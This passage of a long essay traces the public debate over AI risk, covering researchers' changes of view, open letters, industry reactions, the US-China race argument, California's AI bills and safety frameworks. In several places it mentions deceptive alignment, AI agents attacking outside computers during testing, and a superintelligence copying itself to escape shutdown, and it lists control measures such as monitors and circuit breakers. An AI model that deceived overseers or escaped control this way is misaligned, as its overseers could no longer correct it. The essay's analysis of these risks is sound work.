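He gave machine perception as the main reason. For fifty years researchers had built methods for planning and reasoning that assumed a description of the world would be supplied, but robots could hardly see or hear. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove more or less "blind". Once machines could recognise what was in front of them, decades of work on planning and reasoning suddenly became more useful.

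Deep learning had made the difference, and its success had surprised the field. The main ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well, and many researchers had given up on them in the meantime. Selman took their success as evidence that hardware had been holding AI back. He also pointed to the unprecedented commercial interest in AI from Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu.

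The speed of progress surprised some experts. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be one of the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do, and that it would take at least twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw, then wondered aloud to Khatchadourian whether human intelligence might be the same thing. Tom Mitchell, who had sat on the AAAI panel, said that 25 years earlier he had felt there were gaping holes in what researchers knew, but that he no longer felt that way.

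Selman thought this left open what to do. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 could contain their experiments in secure laboratories, and they faced an immediate risk themselves. Software is much harder to contain, and the same vision system can guide a weapon or a car. He thought researchers were more likely to agree on adding safeguards to AI systems, perhaps including separate AI modules to monitor them.

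### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and their critics together in Puerto Rico. The physicist Max Tegmark, who hosted the meeting, told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, the meeting ran from 2 to 4 January and Musk attended.

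An open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists more than 70 initial signatories, including DeepMind's three founders and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. More than 11,000 people have signed since. The list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Hinton, Bengio, senior researchers at Microsoft and IBM, and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google and later helped found OpenAI. It also includes LeCun, Etzioni and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, none of whom became known for worrying about superintelligence.

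They could all sign because the letter asked for little. It recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask anyone to slow down. It was also optimistic about AI, suggesting that an end to disease and poverty was not unthinkable.

The letter therefore shows that safety had become a respectable research topic, but it is weak evidence of how many signatories thought AI might escape control. That respectability was still valuable. AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the text at the end of the year as a letter from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), with DeepMind's founders among the co-authors. When Musk offered $10 million for safety research, academics applied for the money rather than ridiculing him. Bostrom was pleased, but he worried that interest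 in nearer problems, such as privacy and unemployment, would displace concern about the distant ones.

Inside the companies, change had begun slightly earlier. When Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, reportedly for half a billion dollars, DeepMind required that Google never use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to human-level AI. Google agreed to these terms months before Bostrom's book came out, which suggests that at least some people building AI were worried about its risks without prompting from outsiders. By July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence, and admitted that it did not yet know how to do so.

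### Two pioneers change their minds

Bengio and Hinton had both signed the 2015 letter, but neither thought at the time that dangerous AI was close. Their later change of mind mattered because they and LeCun had done more than almost anyone to make deep learning work. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. He took the ones he found as a sign that the system was still far from deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it worked. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected.

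GPT-4 affected Bengio more. It reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had argued in his papers that such reasoning would require ingredients that AI systems still lacked. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply some of them, so he now had two reasons to expect faster progress. He had believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

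He then read more about safety and reached what he called a critically important conclusion, that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. ChatGPT had less to do with this part of his change of mind, because nobody had known how to do it in 2019 either. But new evidence had shortened the timescale, which made the danger feel personal. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and his small grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

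Hinton's views on control changed much less than people often suppose, and the main difference by 2023 was his urgency. At the 2015 meeting he told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "No sooner than 2070". Asked whether people could control it, he said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton gave slightly different accounts of his earlier forecast. He told CBS in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less, according to Prakash (2023) in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. Weeks later he told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*. The discrepancy matters little because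 both earlier forecasts put the danger decades away. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Using ChatGPT helped change Hinton's mind. He had once written to Fox News that it was "an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. ChatGPT first answered that the phrase implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it explained that the joke compared the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reported that Hinton was astonished. He had thought of neural networks as a project that might succeed a century later, after his death.

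When critics called language models glorified autocomplete, Hinton replied that a system can only become really good at predicting the next word by understanding what the text means. He had long assumed, as MIT Sloan reported, that computer models were weaker than the brain, but he came to think that digital machines had a decisive advantage. Bengio found this persuasive, explaining that people exchange about 39 bits of information per second when they speak, while computers can pass what they have learned to one another many orders of magnitude faster. If so, a machine that matched human intelligence in other respects would surpass it almost at once.

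### How the industry received Hinton

The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton, 75, had resigned from Google after ten years there. He objected when people took the resignation as a protest against the company. According to WHDH, he wrote that he had left so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He had not signed the open letter calling for a pause, but he told the Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

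Google thanked Hinton in a statement by its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who praised his "foundational breakthroughs" and, in a part quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that he would miss him. On the warning, Dean said only that Google remained committed to a responsible approach and was learning to understand emerging risks "while also innovating boldly". He didn't dispute Hinton's fears or say what the company would do about them. Hinton had also spoken to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but neither disclosed what they discussed.

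In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, says Hinton should have spoken out while he had power at Google, especially after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. Mitchell lost her own job in the aftermath. Google's treatment of the two women makes its courtesy to Hinton seem partly due to his rank. But the cases differ, because Hinton took care not to criticise Google, while Gebru had studied the harms of large language models, which Google was building.

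Other researchers still criticized some warnings about AI, despite Hinton's standing. Aidan Gomez, who had co-written "Attention Is All You Need" as a 20-year-old intern, was by then running Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. He dismissed talk of models gaining access to nuclear weapons as unproductive and harmful to practical policy.

By the autumn of 2023 the pioneers of deep learning were arguing with one another in public. A year earlier, LeCun and Hinton had defended the technique together against critics who said it had "hit a wall". Now Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other experts in a paper urging companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, while Ng told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to shut out competitors. LeCun, who worked for Meta, wrote instead that some technology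 leaders were sincerely worried but wrong, and that they suffered from an "unwarranted superiority complex". He also thought they were mistaken to believe that superhuman AI was imminent and would resemble current language models.

The researchers remained friends despite the quarrel. VentureBeat noted that Ng had posted a photograph of himself at Hinton's retirement party, and that LeCun had posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio. Bengio mentioned in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that he had since debated LeCun many times, though neither had persuaded the other.

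Several of the most powerful executives avoided the subject. When an interviewer on *Good Morning America* asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote to shareholders in 2024 about AI's astounding benefits but did not mention the danger. Nadella did speak about it. He told *WIRED* that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, days after his own chief technology officer had signed the extinction statement. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, although he had signed the 2015 letter. Those who avoided the subject may not have been worried, or they may have seen nothing to gain from discussing it.

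### Evidence or prestige?

The timing suggests that researchers changed their minds mainly because of new evidence. Their opinions shifted after deep learning began to succeed and again after ChatGPT and GPT-4, though the central arguments had barely changed. Bengio is the clearest example. Russell's 2019 book did not persuade him, so hearing the arguments from an eminent colleague was not enough. He was not simply following Hinton either, since he signed the call for a pause in March 2023, before Hinton resigned.

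Prestige probably mattered more to everyone else. The Slate Star Codex *Book Review* valued *Human Compatible* partly as proof that top scientists now took the danger seriously, since the previous book used to show this was by a philosophy professor. Most politicians and journalists cannot judge a neural network for themselves, so they reasonably rely on someone who can. But this meant that they took an argument much more seriously when it came from Hinton than when it had come from Bostrom, who had set it out in more detail.

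Even Hinton needed more than his reputation to draw wide attention to his warnings. He was already highly regarded in November 2015, when *The New Yorker* printed his remark about control, but it caused far less of a stir than his warnings did in 2023. By then millions of people had used ChatGPT, and he had left his job to speak out.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers a good reason to abandon the view that capable machines were centuries away. They provided much less evidence about whether such machines would resist correction, so LeCun and Ng could look at the same systems and remain unconvinced. Prestige could not settle that question, because the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award were split two to one.

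## The argument that alarm costs society the benefits of AI

Some critics thought the warnings were harmful as well as wrong. LeCun and Ng mostly disputed the science, but think tanks, investors and politicians also asked what fear of AI would cost. Their argument has four steps:

- AI can bring large gains in health, safety and income.
- Warnings of catastrophe frighten the public and lawmakers.
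- A frightened society invests less in AI, restricts it and adopts it later.
- People end up poorer and sicker than they needed to be.

This argument works only if the danger is small or restrictions would do little to reduce it, and the people who make it often leave that premise out. A restriction can deprive society of large benefits and still be worth having if it prevents something worse.

### The Luddite Award

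In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "scientists and luminaries" who had raised alarms about AI in 2015, naming Musk and Hawking in particular. The award is named after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. ITIF had announced ten nominees in December and let the public vote for a month. The AI "alarmists" won with 27% of the vote, beating campaigners for a ban on killer robots, states that had banned red-light cameras, and the paper industry, which opposed electronic labelling.

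ITIF argued that the alarm distracted people from AI's enormous benefits and could discourage investment. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday scenarios frighten lawmakers and ordinary people, and probably make them less willing to support AI research and adopt the technology. He wanted faster AI development because he expected it to raise productivity and wages. ITIF (2015) had argued more generally, in its list of nominees, that a society that does not support risk-taking and new technology will stagnate.

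Atkinson said that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, and that it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe. This weakens his case that Musk was scaring money away from AI, since Musk was investing in it himself. Atkinson's claim was a forecast, as his announcement of the award named no investor or government agency that had pulled back.

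*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity that February, called the “Luddite” label a dishonest way of cutting off debate. It agreed that some alarms, such as those about vaccination, are bogus, but argued that the honest response was to point out the errors. Some restrictions on technology are also useful, such as the Montreal Protocol, which took ozone-destroying chemicals off the market. Even the original Luddites had a reasonable fear, because machines did threaten their jobs. Mechanisation eventually raised British living standards, but it hurt many skilled workers first, so a society can gain from a technology while the people who resisted it lose.

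### Meltdowns and cheap electricity

Later in 2016 Oren Etzioni, arguing against Bostrom, complained that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's potential benefits, such as preventing medical errors and car accidents. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

They pointed out that Bostrom expected a magnificent future if people succeeded in controlling AI, so he could hardly have overlooked the benefits. They then compared AI to nuclear power, where some engineers study how a reactor might melt down. It would be absurd, they argued, to accuse those engineers of forgetting that reactors could produce cheap electricity, or to tell them to stop because it might be very cheap. Etzioni did not address the comparison in his published response.

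The comparison is a good answer to Etzioni because a disaster can also destroy the benefits of a technology. Chernobyl probably did more to turn people against nuclear power than any engineer's study of meltdowns. In 2023 four British academies took a similar view of AI in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. They called it essential to deal with both immediate harms and existential risk if people were to enjoy the benefits.

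However, Dafoe and Russell were defending the study of a risk, while ITIF was also worried about what frightened governments would do. That worry is reasonable, because a country can respond to a real danger and still make itself worse off. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear reactors and burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and air pollution from coal kills people. The reactor analogy doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, or whether to build the reactor at all. For AI, that depends on how much a particular rule would reduce the danger and how much benefit it would delay.

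### The letters of 2023

The mildest reply to the pause letter was an open letter on the AAAI website from 19 of the association's current and former presidents. They wrote that AI already helped with thousands of cancer screenings a day and had revealed the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins in two years. They expected it to transform healthcare, education and engineering. They acknowledged that AI could make errors, give biased advice, threaten privacy, help criminals and affect jobs, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. They asked governments to fund research on large models and to "insightfully regulate applications", but did not ask anyone to pause.

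The AAAI panel of 2009 had advised researchers to tell the public about AI's promise, and both its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, signed the new letter. But the Future of Life Institute also lists Selman as a signer of its call for a six-month pause. He evidently thought a person could praise AI's benefits and still want developers to pause.

Thomas Dietterich, another former AAAI president who signed, was less receptive to the extinction statement that May. He told VentureBeat that he was "baffled" by the position of its prominent signatories, and contrasted their vague warnings with AI researchers' concrete advances. He admitted that researchers like him had an interest too, since they win funding by convincing agencies and companies that better AI will bring benefits. Ng responded to the statement by arguing that AI would be key to solving existential risks. If he is right, slowing AI down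 also carries risks.

The British Computer Society, now known as BCS, published a blunter letter, which more than 1,370 people signed. It began, "AI is not an existential threat to humanity", but gave no reason for ruling the threat out. In the same opening sentence, the signatories called AI a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". The society's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said that AI would grow up to be a trusted co-pilot and not the Terminator.

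The BCS signatories wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, supported by "fully resourced regulation". BCS opposed a pause because not every country would obey and bad actors would gain an advantage. It preferred to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. This works well for a hiring program that discriminates against women, because the harm comes from using it, but less well for an AI agent that breaks out of its developer's computers during testing, before anyone has put it on the market.

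According to the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), which came out of an October 2023 roundtable with the UK government, a focus on speculative, long-term risks may lead people to doubt that anyone is dealing with present ones, which then makes them pessimistic about AI. If so, governments could prevent much of the pessimism by visibly working on both, without anyone having to keep quiet about the risk of extinction.

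### Andreessen's essay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the boldest case for AI's benefits in an essay published in June 2023 on the website of his investment firm, a16z. Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that human intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, including health, income and scientific knowledge, so machines that add to it should improve these things further. He predicted a patient tutor for every child, many new medicines and much faster economic growth. He did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought that when companies use AI to produce more with less, prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and the new demand creates jobs. He called the development of AI "a moral obligation".

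Andreessen compared fear of AI to earlier panics about electric lighting, cars and radio. He conceded that many new technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern. But he called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is not alive and doesn't want anything, any more than a toaster does. Samuel had said much the same in 1960, and Russell's coffee robot is a counterexample. Andreessen made a better point when he asked what evidence would prove the warners wrong, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. This was a fair criticism in 2023, though companies and government institutes now test models for dangerous abilities.

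Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, wrote sharp notes in the margins of the essay. He noticed that Andreessen promised AI tutors with infinite compassion and then insisted that AI was only code. Jacobs also complained that Andreessen credited intelligence with medicine and art but ignored its role in making weapons. AI that adds to every human ability will presumably add to the harmful ones too. Andreessen agreed that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with them.

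The comparison with earlier panics has a similar weakness. Andreessen relied on an online collection of past fears about technology, and Jacobs asked whether it included anyone whose predictions of harm had been correct. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer are one example. Andreessen also had money at stake, since his firm had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME. His critics could fairly mention this, but it does not make his economic argument wrong.

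### Denying the risk or weighing it

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, distinguished denialists, who dismiss the danger of AI and think the benefits far outweigh it, from sceptics, who accept that there is some danger but doubt how large it is and want more research. The distinction is useful, but their account of denialism combines two separate beliefs, since a person can think the danger is serious and still expect the benefits to be greater.

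Two optimists quoted in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) illustrate the difference. Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Palm Computing, said there was "no existential threat" in the coming decades. Horvitz did not expect people to lose control of AI either, but he said this was because they would be very proactive in how they used it. His optimism depended on somebody doing safety work much more than Hawkins's did.

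The size of AI's benefits hardly matters to someone who sees no danger, because they would consider any restriction a waste, but anyone who admits some danger has to weigh it against the benefits. The AAAI presidents, BCS and Andreessen did not estimate how much benefit society would lose from a six-month pause, although economists have since modeled the losses from delay.

Politicians who want to weigh AI's risks against its benefits often sound as if they deny the risks. In a speech printed in The Spectator, the US vice president, JD Vance, told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. But Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that Vance also said he did not mean that all safety concerns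 "go out the window".

### Losing to China

By then, American politicians were increasingly worried that another country would get the benefits of AI first. Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI and borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." President Trump's administration made the idea official policy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" that will bring the winner prosperity and national security. In a passage that Asia Times quoted, the plan compares this contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

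ITIF feared that people would have to wait for the benefits. In the race argument, a rival's progress is itself a loss, so a slowdown could be harmful even if the technology arrived on time, because it might arrive in China.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The next day, in a phone call with Jensen Huang at a conference, he called the idea "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more cautious. He wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but did not want the country to lose its edge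 over China.

The claim that the AI race is decisive is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax. Coming second would be a disaster if AI gave its owner overwhelming military power, or if a small lead grew by itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion. But a system that powerful is what people who warn about AI fear. If AI is more like electricity, a country a year or two behind can still have most of the benefits. It is also unclear what would count as winning at AI, whereas the space race had an obvious end once the goal was the Moon.

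Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, avoided this problem by accepting the danger. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that every month of lead would also matter for safety, because the risks are greatest in a close race. This is the best version of the argument, but a lead makes people safer only if the leading country is willing to give up some of it. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thought in September 2026 that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. Trump also said that the United States was ahead, but took this as a reason to keep going.

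Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hoped that Chinese developers would see the same problems and agree to slow down too, but China's first reactions were not encouraging. Its foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quoted, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Trump, by contrast, said that China would benefit most if the United States slowed down, but he was picturing the United States slowing down alone. A deal that slowed both countries would answer his objection but satisfy China less, because it could preserve the American lead.

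### Investment, users and benefits since 2016

ITIF's forecast has not come true so far. The warnings became much louder after 2016, but investors still put far more money into AI. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 put worldwide corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, more than thirteen times the 2014 figure. Many of the loudest warnings came from the San Francisco Bay Area, yet companies there received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

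Some of the people who warned about AI also helped attract investment in it. Musk and Altman helped launch OpenAI in December 2015, the same month that ITIF nominated the "alarmists" for its award, and OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off the investment boom. Claims that a technology could transform or destroy the world may attract at least as many investors as they deter.

The warnings did not keep the public away from AI either. In 2023, Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research nonprofit, talked to VentureBeat about models that millions of people used. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI.

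Researchers have measured some of the benefits. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures, a year after he signed the extinction statement. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists who used AI found 6.1 breast cancers per thousand women screened, compared with 5.1 with standard screening, and had 44% fewer scans to read. This result is promising, although finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent deaths. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 14% more problems an hour. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved at all. These are substantial gains in particular jobs, though much narrower than the general boom Andreessen predicted.

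Investment might still have grown faster without the alarm. In September 2026 NDTV Profit ran a headline attributing a fall of more than 1% in the Nasdaq share index to both the calls for a slowdown and oil at $110 a barrel. Nobody can tell from one day's trading how much each contributed, and the fall was tiny compared with the growth of the previous decade.

Many Americans have turned against part of the AI industry, but mostly for reasons that ITIF did not predict. Superville and Tang found members of both parties worried about the data centres that companies were building near small towns, and many communities trying to block them. Talk of extinction may have made people more suspicious, but they complained about more immediate problems: lost farmland, water supplies and electricity bills.

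### California's two bills

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, is the best test of whether alarm leads to restrictive laws. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, wanted developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, as The Hill reported, and to be liable for certain severe harms. Because Congress had passed no such law, the bill would in practice have set a national standard. Its opponents lobbied intensely and called it an innovation killer, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024).

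Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the more thoughtful opponents of California's proposed AI safety bill. She argued that developers would hold back if the law could punish them for what other people did with their models. She also objected to requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, saying this would discourage them from publishing models that others could build on. But AI companies were divided over the bill, as Crouse (2024) noted in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, and Musk supported it.

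Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he also objected on safety grounds. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give people a false sense of security, since smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. Li had helped lead the expert group whose report shaped it. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle dangerous capabilities. The law also gives companies and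 the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and allows fines. To spread the benefits of AI, it creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. The law firm Steptoe noted that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems, but the final law requires neither.

SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, so Newsom's complaint about a false sense of security applies to the law he signed. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of companies than the bill he vetoed. This suggests that when he vetoed that bill, Newsom was more worried about losing innovation than about missing small but dangerous models, though the experts' report may also have reassured him before he signed SB 53.

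The history of the two bills supports part of ITIF's argument. Concern about catastrophe led lawmakers to pass a restrictive bill, but the argument about benefits then helped defeat it. In Congress, even narrow attempts to regulate AI had failed by September 2026. Alarm has therefore done AI companies little harm so far, partly because people who shared ITIF's worry fought the restrictions and usually won. If they start to lose, the next decade could test the forecast better than the last one did.

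## The argument that careful development can manage the risk without slowing progress

Some people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but see no need to slow AI development. Engineers, courts, regulators and customers have made other dangerous technologies fairly safe, mostly by finding faults and fixing them, and these people expect the same methods to work for AI. Those who make this case for responsible development have more to prove than people who deny the danger, because they need to show that the precautions would work.

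### Brown and Duguid's reply to Bill Joy

In April 2000 *Wired*, which had championed new technology for most of a decade, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a long warning by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species, and he saw "no plan, no control, no brakes". He most feared things that copy themselves, because an engineered virus or a tiny machine could multiply without further human help.

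John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied within the month in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They thought Joy could see the technology clearly but not the society around it. Governments, courts, protest movements and markets all push back on a technology as it arrives, so it rarely follows the straight line that forecasters predict. In the 1950s, for example, futurists expected every house to have its own nuclear generator, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power.

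*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) reports that as late as 1974 experts predicted about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified crops also looked unstoppable until protesters, shoppers and European regulators turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with contaminated crops.

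Brown and Duguid thought warnings like Joy's could be useful. They believed that Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society, helped prevent those outcomes by alarming people into action. This is a more balanced account of warnings than ITIF's, which treated alarm mainly as harmful.

But Brown and Duguid's examples don't show that a society can control a technology without slowing it. Nuclear power and modified crops show that society can slow a technology, but also that doing so can mean giving up much of what the technology promised. Some of the slowing of nuclear power came only after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Brown and Duguid were also calm about robots because machines could not learn in any significant way and lacked the common sense of a five-year-old, a reason that AI has since undermined.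 They called society's responses humanity's best hope, but did not promise that society would cope.

### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they want to keep capable systems from getting immense power, whereas Bostrom wanted to make sure that a system with such power would have good goals.

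Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, rather than when a lab invents it. Organisations are slow to adopt AI for work where mistakes have serious consequences, and with good reason. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point a warning was of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then.

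Slow adoption gives people time to notice a bad system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paper clips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would then put it in charge of anything important. On this view, Bostrom's paper-clip machine would fail long before it was dangerous.

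They also recommend controls that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors check a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves oddly. A fail-safe puts the system into a harmless state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a sudden crash. Operators follow the rule of least privilege, giving the system access only to what its task requires.

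They want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would also make bioweapons harder to build by controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which works against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

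The paper-clip robot gets caught because it is stupid. A more capable system might behave well on small jobs until people trusted it with large ones. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers already test for it. But some engineering problems take decades to solve, so calling deception an engineering problem is not very reassuring.

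Their claim that harm comes mainly from use also looks weaker now that AI agents have attacked outside computers during testing. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that people will adopt advanced AI slowly and that control is enough without alignment.

### Points at which people could intervene

One argument is that a machine would have to get past people many times before it could threaten humanity, and they could stop it at any point. Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, so it would want to keep them alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an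 AI tried to wipe them out. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned such remarks into a formal argument with five checkpoints. People can decide:

- whether to build a superintelligence at all;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
- whether to automate the entire economy;
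- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- whether to shut it down once it becomes threatening.

Swoboda and colleagues thought only the first was promising. Once a superintelligence exists, it is by definition far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off. They are right if all these abilities appear at once. But if the abilities appear gradually, people will encounter weaker systems first, and the later checkpoints will be much more useful.

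The first checkpoint works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubted that people would do either. Models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and no frontier lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The researchers argued that if labs would not stop then, there is little reason to expect them to stop when far more money is at stake. That inference was fair in 2025, but a year later a frontier lab withheld its best model from the public.

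### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company tries to fix the checkpoints in advance. The framework is a set of published rules that link dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards it must then have. Companies differ in the details, but the process usually goes something like this:

1. The company decides which abilities would be dangerous and sets a threshold for each. For example, it might choose the point at which a model could guide someone with no training in biology through making a deadly virus.
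2. Testers try to get the model to show those abilities. They have to try hard, because a determined criminal will.
3. The company compares the results with the threshold. It should leave a margin for error, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.
4. If the model is over the threshold, or close to it, the company adds the safeguards that its rules require. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, screen questions and answers with a separate program, and guard the weights against theft. If the safeguards are not good enough, it holds the model back.
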